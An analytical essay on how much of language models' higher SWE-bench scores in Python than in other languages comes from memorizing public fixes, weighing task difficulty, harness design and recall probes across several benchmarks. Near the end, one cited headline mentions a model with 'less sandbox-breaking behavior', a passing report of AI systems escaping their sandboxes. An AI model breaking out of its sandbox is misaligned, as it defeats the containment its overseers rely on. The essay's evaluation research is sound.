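# How much of the Python lead on SWE-bench comes from memorization

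## What the scores measure and how memory could raise them

SWE-bench is a fixed set of tasks for testing language models that write code. The tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software, and a model passes a task if its change to the code satisfies the project's own tests. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, assembled 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, all in Python. The best model they tried, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. By February 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of 500 tasks, had reached 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

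Other groups have since built benchmarks with the same design in Java, TypeScript, Go, Rust and other languages, and models have scored much lower on them. Models may be better at Python, or the newer tasks may be harder or have worse tests. The models may also be partly remembering the Python fixes, because the 12 Python projects are famous and their bugs and fixes were public for years before the models were trained. All of these explanations can be true at once, and a score alone can't separate them.

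### Building and grading a task

A repository is a project's code together with its history, and most open-source repositories are hosted on the website GitHub. Users open issues to report faults or request features. A developer who wants to resolve an issue submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which the maintainers merge or reject. A patch is a file that lists the lines to add and delete.

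Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from the 12 repositories. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, which left 11,407 candidates. They then ran each candidate's tests before and after the human fix. They dropped tasks that would not install or run and tasks in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function that the human fix introduced, since nobody could guess its name from the issue.

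Each surviving pull request splits in two. The edits to test files become the hidden tests, and everything else becomes the gold patch, the reference solution. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix. It sees neither the gold patch nor the tests. When it hands in a patch, the grading software applies it and runs two groups of tests:

- fail-to-pass tests, which failed before the human fix and passed after it, and so check that the model has dealt with the issue;
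- pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after, and so check that the model has broken nothing else.

A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. Its gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function, in a codebase of about 400,000 lines.

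The grader runs tests on a model's patch and never compares it with the gold patch, so resemblance alone earns no credit. A remembered gold patch is still about the safest answer a model can give, because SWE-bench kept only tasks whose gold patch passes the tests.

The 12 repositories contribute very unequal numbers of tasks.

| Repository | What it is | Tasks in SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Django | web framework | 850 |
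| SymPy | computer algebra system | 386 |
| scikit-learn | machine-learning library | 229 |
| Sphinx | documentation generator | 187 |
| Matplotlib | plotting library | 184 |
| pytest | testing framework | 119 |
| xarray | library for labelled arrays | 110 |
| Astropy | astronomy library | 95 |
| Pylint | code checker | 57 |
| Requests | library for web requests | 44 |
| seaborn | statistical charts | 22 |
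| Flask | small web framework | 11 |

Jimenez and colleagues chose SWE-bench's repositories from the 100 most downloaded Python packages of August 2023, reasoning that heavily used projects tend to have good documentation and well-kept code. Their popularity also makes these projects likely to appear in training data. Brand and Denain (2025) argue in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that models have probably already been exposed to the repositories' architecture, style and even particular issues.

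Verified came out of a suspicion that many of the original tasks were unfair. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers with Python experience reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers assigned to each. They rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue text was, and again on how far the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if it had another major fault. This deliberately strict rule removed 68.3% of the tasks. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many as it could of those that would take a developer more than an hour, then filled the set up to 500 at random. Only 45 of the 500 are in that harder group. Nearly half of Verified's tasks come from Django, by Brand and Denain's count, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Later audits still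 found flawed tests in Verified.

The screening alone raised scores considerably. With the best open-source harness (the software that gives a model its tools and collects its patch), OpenAI's GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of Verified. Both use the same 12 Python repositories, and GPT-4o predates Verified, so its training data can't have included anything published about the subset. The 17-point rise most likely comes from which tasks the reviewers kept. OpenAI found that scores also rose within individual difficulty levels, as expected if the reviewers mostly removed impossible tasks. Scores on a benchmark in another language could plausibly be that much lower because its tasks were screened less strictly, even if skill and memorization made no difference.

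The multilingual benchmarks copy the basic design, in which each task has a real issue, the code before the fix, and hidden tests that fail until the fix is applied. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) covers Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++, with 1,632 tasks from 39 repositories. Its annotators also checked tasks by hand and estimated how long each would take to fix, using the same time bands as the reviewers of Verified. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) lists several more benchmarks, including SWE-PolyBench (Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript) and single-language sets such as SWE-bench-java. Despite the shared design, the tasks are not equivalent, because the projects differ in size and age, their users write longer or shorter reports, their test suites vary in strictness, and different people screened the tasks.

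### Contamination and memorization

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test tasks, their solutions or discussion of them. Memorization means that the model can reproduce specific training content that the prompt does not supply.

SWE-bench is almost certainly contaminated for any recent model. OpenAI acknowledged this when it published SWE-bench Verified, and Brand and Denain note that ready-made collections of GitHub issues and pull requests are openly available as training data. Contamination does not imply that models have memorized the tasks, because prompting may not recover a fix that appeared once among a vast number of training documents.

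Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, showed eight models the lines of code just before each place that the gold patch changes, and checked whether the models continued with the exact text of the fix. Depending on the model, this happened at least once in 11.7% to 31.6% of the tasks in Verified, although all the fixes had long been public. These figures are only a rough guide to memorization, because a model can guess a short fix without having memorized it, and a different prompt might bring out more memorized fixes.

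Exposure also doesn't always show up in the score. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before 2023 with later ones and found little difference for most models: Claude 2, told which files needed editing, resolved 4.87% of the older tasks and 4.23% of the newer ones. They took this as a promising sign that models were not just regenerating later versions of the code. That was a fair reading in 2023, but a memory effect would be hard to detect with resolve rates under 5%, and the start of 2023 only roughly matches the date each model's training data ended.

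Recall tests can also miss contamination, so a negative result is weaker evidence against it than it seems. OpenAI's 2026 audit compares contamination to showing students an exam and its answers in advance. They may not memorize the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. Similarly, a model that cannot recite a fix may still be more likely to solve the problem because it saw the fix in training.

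### Three kinds of prior knowledge

One task in Verified comes from an issue that reported a small bug in how Django checked usernames. Two classes compared each username with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) that ended in a dollar sign. In Python, a dollar sign matches at the end of a text but also just before a final line break, so a username ending in a line break was accepted. The human fix replaced the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

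A model could solve this task through instance recall, which is memory of the task itself. If its training data included the issue and the fix, it could write the change without opening any files.

A language model may also know the repository without having seen the bug. Django keeps its username validators in `django/contrib/auth/validators.py` and its model fields (the definitions of what a database column holds) under `django/db/models/fields`. A language model that has learned this layout goes straight to the right file in a codebase averaging more than 6,000 files, though it still has to work out what is wrong.

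A model that had never seen Django could still search for the class names in the issue, read the pattern and spot the problem with the dollar sign, because it has learned how regular expressions behave in Python. This language skill would be just as useful in a company's private code.

In a comparison between languages, a model's familiarity with a repository should count as memory, because it does not carry over to unfamiliar projects. Calling it cheating seems harsh, though, since it is useful to a developer who works on Django all day.

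Memory of a benchmark task is also hard to separate from knowledge of the project. In another Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, while working on the task, mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. This is knowledge of the project's release history and need not involve memory of the task, but skill in Python alone would not have supplied the name. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) grades recall in four levels: nothing, the affected files or symbols, the logic of the repair, and the text of the patch or its tests. Naming the right file could reflect memory of the task or just knowledge of the project, so the lower levels are hard to assign to one kind of memory.

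### Taking the gap apart

Suppose one model attempts both a Python benchmark and one in another language, with the same harness. Its resolve rate on each is roughly its language skill (S), minus what it loses to hard tasks and bad tests (D), plus the help it gets from memory (M). With p for the Python set and x for the other, the observed gap is

Rₚ − Rₓ = (Sₚ − Sₓ) + (Dₓ − Dₚ) + (Mₚ − Mₓ)

or, in words, the difference in language skill, plus the difference in task difficulty and test quality, plus the difference in the help from memory. If the two scores come from different harnesses there is a fourth term, and it need not be small. Brand and Denain report that a custom harness lifted Claude 3.7 from 62.3% to 70.2% on Verified.

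M compares the model's actual score with the score it would have had if its training had included the same amount of the language but none of these repositories or issues. This comparison is hard to make, and for a commercial model it would require training the model again.

Memory explains the gap only through the last bracket, which is the difference between the points it adds to each score. Proof that a model remembers SWE-bench establishes that Mₚ is above zero, but not that memory adds less to the multilingual score. The multilingual benchmarks also draw on public repositories, many of them well known, and if memory adds ten points to both scores, it accounts for none of the gap.

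A rate of recall is also not a number of points. Remembering a fix raises the score only on tasks that the model would otherwise have failed. To take invented figures, let a model remember 20% of the fixes and be able to solve 70% of the tasks without help. If the remembered tasks are no easier or harder than the rest, memory adds at most 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 points. The better the model, the less room memory has to help. (This also means that the three terms are not truly independent, and the equation is a bookkeeping device, useful so long as nobody leans on it too hard. The `edit_only` case shows another link between them, since memory is worth most where the tests demand something that the issue leaves out.)

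One way to get at the last bracket is to measure old and fresh tasks in both languages. Fresh tasks are ones created after the model's training data ended, or after its release, so the model cannot have memorized them. The quantity of interest is

(old Python − fresh Python) − (old other-language − fresh other-language)

The figures in this table are invented.

| | Old tasks | Fresh tasks | Drop |
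|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| Other language | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Gap | 25 points | 15 points | 10 points |

The first subtraction, within a language, cancels skill in that language. The second cancels whatever makes fresh tasks harder or easier in both languages alike. The remaining 10 points are the extra benefit of memory on the old Python tasks, out of an original gap of 25 points. If the fresh score in the other language were 35% instead, both languages would drop by 15 points and memory's share of the gap would be zero. A study of Python alone would produce the same result in both cases.

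The design assumes that difficulty changes by the same amount in both languages between the old tasks and the fresh ones. But an old Python project may have few easy bugs left while a young Rust project still has plenty, and then part of the 10 points would come from a change in difficulty.

The source of the fresh tasks also matters. If they come from the same repositories as the old ones, familiarity with those repositories helps on both sets and mostly cancels out, so the 10 points measure only instance recall, and some of the remaining 15 may still come from memory. Tasks from repositories the model has never seen would remove both instance recall and familiarity, but their difficulty and tests would also differ.

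The design also needs many tasks. With 200 in each of the four cells, the hypothetical 10-point result would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, too large to rule out zero. Even with 500 per cell, the standard error would still be about 4 points.

Liang and colleagues do part of this. Besides Verified, they use 217 more recent issues from the same Python repositories and 75 tasks from C# repositories, built by the same procedure. But the C# tasks aren't split by age, and the recent Python issues are recent only relative to SWE-bench, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training. Chen and colleagues make a related double subtraction by disguising the code in both old and fresh tasks and comparing the two drops in score. Their issue-resolution tests use only SWE-bench Verified and fresh tasks outside it and don't compare languages, so they give evidence about Mₚ but not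 Mₓ.

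## The reported gap between Python and other languages

In April 2025, *Multi-SWE-bench* tested the same models and harnesses on Python and seven other languages, and the models did far better on Python. The Python tasks were the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The paper adapted three open-source harnesses, Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands, to work outside Python. With the adapted OpenHands, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 52.2% of the Python tasks and 9.3% of the tasks in the other languages (151 of 1,632), a gap of about 43 points. Among the other languages, it did best on Java, at 21.9%, and worst on TypeScript, at 2.2%.

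A second benchmark from about the same time, SWE-bench Multilingual, showed a gap less than half as large. Kabir Khandpur built it with the SWE-bench team. It has 300 tasks in nine languages, from 42 repositories by the announcement's count, and it works with SWE-bench's grading software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using SWE-agent, resolved 43% of these tasks, compared with 63% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

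A point or two of the 20-point gap between the Verified and Multilingual scores could come from the way the two runs were set up. The announcement gives a cost limit of $2.50 for the Multilingual run but no settings for the Verified run, which scored 63%. That score is at least normal for this model, since Anthropic's own figure on Verified was 63.7%, according to Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026).

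The two benchmarks tested the same model, and their results by language can stand side by side.

| Language | Multi-SWE-bench, adapted OpenHands | SWE-bench Multilingual, SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Python (Verified) | 52.2% | 63% |
| Java | 21.9% | 53.5% |
| Rust | 15.9% | 58.1% |
| C++ | 14.7% | 28.6% (with C) |
| C | 8.6% | 28.6% (with C++) |
| Go | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| JavaScript | 5.1% | 34.9% (with TypeScript) |
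| TypeScript | 2.2% | 34.9% (with JavaScript) |
| PHP | not included | 48.8% |
| Ruby | not included | 43.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on the two sets of Java tasks differ by 32 points, and its scores on the two sets of Rust tasks differ by 42. Its Python scores differ by 11 points on identical tasks, so perhaps that much comes from the harness and its settings. The remaining 21 points in Java and 31 in Rust would then have to come from the choice of tasks or from how well each harness worked with the language. Memorization of the Python repositories can't explain the Java and Rust differences, because those tasks involve no Python. Two benchmarks in the same language can therefore differ by as much as the gap between Python and other languages that memorization is supposed to explain.

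The results for single languages in Multilingual are also very noisy. Each language has only 42 to 44 tasks, so its score has a standard error of about 7 points, and Rust's 58.1% is statistically indistinguishable from Python's 63%. A single repository can also change a language's score substantially. Claude resolved 2 of the 14 tasks from Caddy, a web server written in Go, and without Caddy its Go score would have been 39% instead of 31%.

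Kabir concluded that language models are more proficient in Python than in other languages. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't hold the tasks constant.

Memorization may also have raised both scores. The repositories in SWE-bench Multilingual come from lists of the 100 most-starred in each language. They include Redis, Terraform, Laravel and three.js, which are about as famous as Django.

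The announcement also breaks the Multilingual results down by the year of the task. If Claude had memorized fixes, it should have done better on the older tasks. It resolved 40% of the tasks from 2023 and earlier (67 of 167) and 46% of those from 2024 and 2025 (61 of 133). The difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could well be chance, but there is no sign that memorization raised the Multilingual score. This check is rough, because many of the 2024 tasks could also have been in the training data and only 16 tasks date from 2025.

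### How much of the gap is difficulty

*Multi-SWE-bench* gives three reasons for the gap it reports, none of them memorization. Its tasks are harder, with 77.1% rated medium or hard, compared with 61.2% in SWE-bench Verified. The methods it uses were designed and tuned for Python, and some languages have features that make their issues harder to resolve.

The first reason is the easiest to check, because the paper also reports results by difficulty. Its annotators rated a task easy if they expected a developer to fix it within 15 minutes, medium if it would take up to an hour, and hard if it would take longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the adapted OpenHands, Python and Java compare as follows. (The Java task counts follow from the published percentages and the total of 128.)

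| Difficulty | Tasks in Verified | Python resolved | Java tasks | Java resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 194 | 71.65% | 27 | 48.15% |
| Medium | 261 | 44.83% | 65 | 23.08% |
| Hard | 45 | 11.11% | 36 | 0% |
| All | 500 | 52.2% | 128 | 21.9% |

Java does have many more hard tasks, 28% of its total against 9% in Verified. To see how much this matters, keep Claude's success rate on each kind of Java task and give Java the same mix of difficulties as Verified:

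0.388 × 48.15 + 0.522 × 23.08 + 0.090 × 0 = 30.7%

Adjusting the Java score to Python's mix of task difficulties shrinks the gap from 30.3 points to 21.5. Adjusting the Python score to Java's mix instead lowers it to 41.0% and leaves a gap of 19.1 points. The mix of difficulties therefore accounts for roughly 9 to 11 of the 30 points, leaving around 20. Because there are so few Java tasks, the adjusted gap has a standard error of about 5 points.

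A cruder calculation for all seven languages together gives a similar answer. Easy tasks make up 22.9% of Multi-SWE-bench and 38.8% of Verified. If all of Claude's 151 successes had been on easy tasks, which is roughly the most favourable case for the difficulty explanation, matching Verified's share of easy tasks would raise its score from 9.3% to about 16%, still 36 points below its Python score.

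These adjustments depend on labels that are annotators' guesses at how long each task takes, and different people rated the Java tasks and Verified. The time bands are also wide, so the medium Java tasks could take close to an hour while the medium Python tasks take 20 minutes. Time estimates also don't capture whether the hidden tests are fair. Some of the remaining 20-point gap is therefore probably due to differences in difficulty that the labels miss.

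A model that could recite the gold patches would pass hard tasks as readily as easy ones. In early 2025, Claude resolved only 5 of the 45 hard tasks in Verified, so it evidently couldn't reproduce complete working fixes for most of them from memory. This is weaker evidence about the easy tasks, because hard tasks tend to have longer patches, which are harder to memorize. An easy task's fix of a line or two might well come from memory.

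Multilingual is no harder than SWE-bench when measured by the size of the gold patch, the usual substitute when tasks have no difficulty labels. Its median gold patch modifies 10 lines, compared with about 15 in the original SWE-bench. But patch size doesn't reliably predict what a model can solve. Claude did best on Rust, even though the Rust fixes in Multilingual were longer than average. The announcement acknowledges that some languages may simply have received harder tasks, and there are no human ratings to check this against.

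### Python tasks from other repositories

A better test for memory of SWE-bench uses Python tasks from other repositories. *SWE-PolyBench* (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,110 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript, and excludes every repository that appears in SWE-bench. If the Python lead came entirely from memory of the 12 SWE-bench repositories, it should have disappeared on these tasks.

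Python came first with all three harnesses tested (Agentless, SWE-agent and Aider), each running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Language | Tasks | Files changed (average) | Functions and classes changed (average) | Agentless | SWE-agent | Aider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 199 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 20.1% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| Java | 165 | 3.6 | 9.8 | 10.9% | 16.4% | 15.8% |
| JavaScript | 1,017 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.2% | 6.5% | 12.6% |
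| TypeScript | 729 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 4.7% | 10.2% | 13.0% |

Python leads the other three languages combined by 11 to 15 points, depending on the harness. The Python scores have standard errors of about 3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude may have seen these Python projects in training as well, and Rashid and colleagues warn of leakage in all four languages. But this lead can't come from anything specific to SWE-bench, such as the thousands of web pages that discuss its tasks.

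Differences in the size of the fixes don't explain this lead very well either. Python fixes touch more functions and classes than JavaScript and TypeScript fixes, though TypeScript fixes are spread over more files. With Aider, Claude resolved 17.7% of the tasks that change one file, 13.9% of those that change two and 8.0% of those that change three. But its 17.7% on single-file tasks across all four languages is still below its 24.1% on Python tasks of every size.

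Subtracting SWE-PolyBench's Python lead from Multi-SWE-bench's doesn't show how much of the lead comes from memorization. With Aider, SWE-PolyBench's Python lead over Java is 8 points, compared with 30 in Multi-SWE-bench, but the 22-point difference could have other causes. SWE-PolyBench's Python tasks are much harder than those in SWE-bench Verified. Their fixes change an average of 2.0 files, compared with 1.2 in Verified, and 5.8 functions and classes, compared with 2.2. Nobody screened the tasks by hand to remove those that a model can't fairly be expected to solve. OpenAI's screening of SWE-bench doubled GPT-4o's score without changing what the model could remember. Harder tasks push every score towards zero, which narrows the gap between languages whether or not memorization plays a part. The two studies also used different models and harnesses.

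SWE-PolyBench shows that the Python lead has some source besides memory of the SWE-bench repositories. Rashid and colleagues suspect that models have learned more from some languages and styles of code than from others because of the make-up of the training data. The resulting skill in Python would help a model just as much in a private Python project. The study's harnesses are another possible source of the lead.

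### Harnesses built for Python

The table above compares three harnesses running the same Claude model, so the model's knowledge of TypeScript is constant. The TypeScript score still ranges from 4.7% to 13.0%, while the Python score varies by only 4 points.

The reason is probably how the harnesses work. Agentless starts by narrowing down which files and functions to change. The original version used a Python-only parser for this step and wrote Python scripts to reproduce the bug. Rashid and colleagues replaced the parser with one that handles all four languages and added commands to run scripts in each, but the results suggest the replacement was not as good. With Agentless, Claude's patches touched 60.9% of the files that needed changing in Python and only 17.5% in TypeScript. With Aider, the figures were 58.2% and 33.3%.

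Part of that difference could still come from memorization, since knowing a project's layout helps a model find the right file. TypeScript repositories in SWE-PolyBench also average about 8,900 files, against 1,900 for Python, so there is more to search. But replacing Agentless with Aider changes neither the model's memory nor the size of the repositories, yet it nearly doubles the share of files found in TypeScript. A harness that handles TypeScript badly will therefore make a model seem to know Python unusually well.

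SWE-agent needs Python 3.11 and certain other packages in the environment where it works, and many of the environments for other languages lacked them. Rashid and colleagues built workarounds, which failed for 18 tasks, and they counted those tasks as failures. These 18 are less than 1% of the 2,110 tasks, so they hardly affect the total. The team also removed a step from Aider and Agentless that runs the project's existing tests on each patch, because it depended on Python's testing tools. They removed it for Python as well, which kept the comparison between languages fair but made the harnesses weaker than the ones people use.

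Multi-SWE-bench shows a hint of the same problem. In one of its JavaScript settings, the model resolved 0% of the easy tasks and 7.62% of the medium ones. This reversal could easily be luck, because there are only 10 easy JavaScript tasks, and a model with a 7.62% chance of solving each would fail all 10 nearly half the time. The failure on easy tasks is harder to explain by luck if they were as easy as the Java ones. Claude resolved 48% of the easy Java tasks, and a model with that chance of solving each JavaScript task would fail all 10 only about once in 700 attempts. Something other than the difficulty of the bugs seems to have lowered the score, perhaps the harness, the environment or the tests, but 10 tasks are too few to tell which.

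These numbers give less support to the third explanation in *Multi-SWE-bench*, features of the languages themselves. If TypeScript were inherently harder for models than JavaScript, they should score lower on it with every harness. In SWE-PolyBench, they score lower on TypeScript with Agentless but higher with SWE-agent. Models also do better on Java than on Rust in Multi-SWE-bench and worse in Multilingual, although Multilingual's samples are too small for this to be strong evidence. Language features surely matter to some extent, but these results show no stable ranking of the languages below Python.

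### The gap in 2026

The scores so far all come from models that are now well behind the frontier. Newer pairs of scores on Verified and Multilingual exist, but most are available only second-hand. In *System Card*, a Hacker News thread, be7a (2026) reproduced Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Wizwand's *Coding on SWE-bench Multilingual* and *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* list scores from February 2026 for models run with OpenHands. The two lists may draw on different reports, so their paired scores are less directly comparable than Anthropic's.

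The last column of the table divides the gap by the share of Multilingual tasks that the model failed. This makes models of different strength easier to compare, because a model that fails few Multilingual tasks cannot have a large gap.

| Model | Harness | Verified | Multilingual | Gap in points | Gap as a share of Multilingual failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-agent | 63% | 43% | 20 | 35% |
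| GLM-4.7 | OpenHands | 70.6% | 66.7% | 3.9 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | OpenHands | 79.0% | 77.5% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's | 80.8% | 77.8% | 3.0 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's | 93.9% | 87.3% | 6.6 | 52% |

The gap has narrowed a great deal. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Multilingual 1.0 (test)* lists a lower Multilingual score for Opus 4.5, 75.2%, but that would still put its gap under 4 points. For the three models in the middle of the table, the gap is at most about one standard error.

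The ceiling on Verified scores explains very little of this. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 as the highest Verified scores by June 2026, and some of the remaining tasks may be impossible to pass fairly. But GLM-4.7 was well below that limit, and it scored only about 8 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Verified, compared with 24 points higher on Multilingual. The ceiling on Multilingual seems to be about as high. LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual*, a tracker of published scores, lists 96.6% for Claude Fable 5.2. Treating 95.5% as a perfect score on Verified and 96.6% as a perfect score on Multilingual widens the gap for Opus 4.6 from 3.0 points to about 4.

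Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The tracker gives no Verified score to go with the 96.6%, but even a perfect score would put Python only 3.4 points ahead, assuming the tracker copied the 96.6% correctly. Its entries deserve some caution, since it also lists 89.5% on Multilingual for Claude Opus 5, while Morph (2026), a software vendor, writes that Opus 5 has no published SWE-bench score. The tracker cites a specific table in Anthropic's system card, so Morph more likely missed the score.

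Fable 5.2's score shows that nearly all of the Multilingual tasks can be passed. Broken tasks therefore can't explain much of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 20-point gap in 2025, unless later models are passing them from memory. The Multilingual tasks could still have been harder than the Python ones, or the harness less suited to them.

Mythos Preview is the exception to the narrowing. It failed about two thirds fewer Verified tasks than Opus 4.6 but only about two fifths fewer Multilingual tasks, so the gap widened from 3.0 to 6.6 points. Memorization could have this effect if the last unsolved Verified tasks are like the `edit_only` case, whose tests check for details that the issue leaves out. The last Multilingual tasks could also have been harder. With only 300 Multilingual tasks, the gap has a standard error of around 2 points, so the gap is probably real, but the increase since Opus 4.6 is less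 certain.

The last column of the table also allows a simple test of whether memory explains the gap. The test assumes that the tasks in both benchmarks are equally hard, that the model is equally good at all the languages, and that memory helps only on Verified. The column is then the share of otherwise failed Verified tasks that the model would have to solve from memory to produce the gap. That share is 35% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If it had stayed at 35%, the gap would have been about 12 points for GLM-4.7 and about 8 for Opus 4.6, but the observed gaps were 3.9 and 3.0.

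Newer models have had more chances to see the Verified tasks and their fixes, so they are unlikely to remember less. GLM-4.7 comes from a different developer and may have been trained on less of SWE-bench, but that doesn't apply to Anthropic's own models. One possibility is that most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap came from something other than memory of Python, such as its skill in other languages or the harness, and later improvements removed it. The other is that memory now helps on Multilingual too.

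The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the Multilingual tasks have been collected in one place online since 2025, and their fixes were public before that. A model trained in 2026 could remember tasks from both benchmarks. The two scores would then converge, but neither would measure skill alone. Anthropic screens both its Multilingual and Verified results for memorized answers, but the scores alone can't show whether the gap closed because models got better at Go and Rust or because they had seen more of the answers.

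## Tests of what models recall without seeing the repository

A more direct way to test for memorization is to hide the repository and ask the model for something only the repository would reveal, such as which file contains a bug or the code of a deleted function. A developer who had never seen the project could only guess, so a model that is reliably right must have learned the answers in training or picked up clues from the question.

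Liang and colleagues devised three tests of what models recall without seeing the repository. The December 2025 version of their paper covers ten models from 2024 and 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Sonnet and 4 Opus from Anthropic, and GPT-4o (in two versions), GPT-4.1, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3 from OpenAI. All ten are old by now, but Liang and colleagues ran two of the tests on C# tasks as well, while most studies of recall look only at Python.

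### Naming the file to change

In the first probe, the model receives the repository's name and the issue text. It writes out its reasoning and then gives one file path. The answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the path of a file that the gold patch changes.

Some issues contain clues to the file's location. In one scikit-learn issue, the user's script imports the `linear_model` module and triggers an error in `RidgeClassifierCV`, which makes the folder easy to infer. Liang and colleagues therefore also report accuracy without the issues that contain file paths or import statements. This filter removes 27% of the tasks in Verified and 15% of the C# tasks.

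They ran the probe on six sets of tasks:

- the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified;
- 200 random tasks from the rest of SWE-bench;
- 217 newer issues from the same 12 repositories, most of them from after the SWE-bench team collected its tasks;
- 245 tasks from seven other popular Python projects (NumPy, SciPy, pandas, PyTorch, Celery, aiohttp and Jupyter Notebook);
- 39 tasks from RefactorBench, which gives hand-written instructions for restructuring Python code across several files;
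- 75 tasks from an internal benchmark of 11 C# repositories.

The table gives the accuracy after filtering. The last column is the plain average over the ten models.

| Task set | Tasks left after filtering | o3 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 365 | 70% | 58.5% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 158 | 63% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 160 | 50% | 39.0% |
| Other popular Python projects | 182 | 47% | 37.4% |
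| RefactorBench | 38 | 42% | 32.7% |
| C# | 64 | 18% | 12.1% |

RefactorBench is hard to compare with the rest because its instructions average 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the issues in SWE-bench Verified average 451.

For o3, the difference between Verified and C# is 52 points, and the sets in between break it into steps:

70 − 18 = (70 − 50) + (50 − 47) + (47 − 18) = 20 + 3 + 29

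For o3, the gap is 20 points between old and newer issues in the same repositories, 3 points between those repositories and other popular Python projects, and 29 points between other Python projects and C#. Each gap has a standard error of about 5 or 6 points. The averages across ten models show a similar pattern, with gaps of 19.5, 1.6 and 25.3 points.

The 20-point gap looks like recall of specific issues, since familiarity with a repository should help with old and newer issues alike. OpenAI's reviewers kept only clearly written issues for Verified, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. o3 still scored 63% on the sample from the rest of SWE-bench, which is mostly tasks the reviewers had rejected. On average, the ten models scored less than 2 points lower on that sample than on Verified.

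That small difference also counts against models having learned Verified in particular, which Liang and colleagues suspect because accuracy is higher on Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench. After filtering, though, o3's 7-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors, and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o did better on the rest (58%) than on Verified (51%). The models seem to know the old SWE-bench issues about equally well, whether or not OpenAI selected them for Verified.

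The 20 points are still only a rough measure of instance recall. Some of the newer issues may also have been in the training data, which would make the difference too small. But newer issues often concern newer code, so a model may fail on them because it is less familiar with that part of the repository, such as a file that developers recently added or moved. The mix of projects may also differ, but the paper doesn't give the breakdown for the newer issues.

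The 3-point step is notably small. Liang and colleagues conclude from models' much lower scores on equally popular Python projects that the models have overfitted to the 12 SWE-bench repositories, but their comparison uses old SWE-bench issues. With newer issues from the same 12 repositories, the advantage almost disappears, and four of the ten models do slightly better on the other projects. The models therefore seem to have about as much general knowledge of NumPy and pandas as of Django and SymPy.

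Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The abstract gives accuracy on the other Python projects, before filtering, as "up to 53%", but the paper's chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus and 55% for o3. Liang and colleagues repeat the 53% in the abstract for the paper's presentation at a software engineering conference in April 2026. A more important inconsistency is in the range for the newer issues, which is 50% to 68% in the text but 43% to 59% in the chart. If the text is right, the best score falls by 8 points from Verified to the newer issues, instead of 17. The chart is probably more reliable, since it has a separate value for every model and task set.

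### Why accuracy is lower in C#

Several explanations besides memorization fit the 29-point drop from other Python projects to C#, so the drop is not a reliable measure of the advantage that memorization gives Python.

Only 64 C# tasks remained after filtering, so o3's 18% amounts to about a dozen correct answers. The standard error is 5 points, far too small for chance alone to explain a 29-point drop. But the tasks come from only 11 repositories, and two or three with unusual layouts could lower the score considerably.

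C# paths may also be harder to guess. In Python, a module's name follows its folders, so a user who mentions `django.db.models.fields` in a bug report has given most of the file's path. C# programmers refer to code by namespace, which doesn't have to match the folder. Larger C# codebases are also usually split into several projects, each in its own folder. The probe gives no credit for near misses, so a model can know roughly where a class belongs and still be marked wrong.

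Liang and colleagues argue that the C# tasks and Verified are about equally complex. The C# repositories average 717 source files, compared with 764 in Verified, and the C# issues are slightly longer. The models therefore had about as many files to choose from and as much text to go on, but these figures don't measure how predictable the file paths were.

The C# projects may also be less famous. The paper's example C# issue is a request for the maintainers of Clean Architecture, a template for starting new applications, to show how they would create new to-do items. Training data surely includes far more discussion of NumPy. If fame explains the drop, the drop reflects a real difference in repository familiarity, but that difference comes from the choice of projects. Models might recall the famous projects in SWE-bench Multilingual about as well as pandas.

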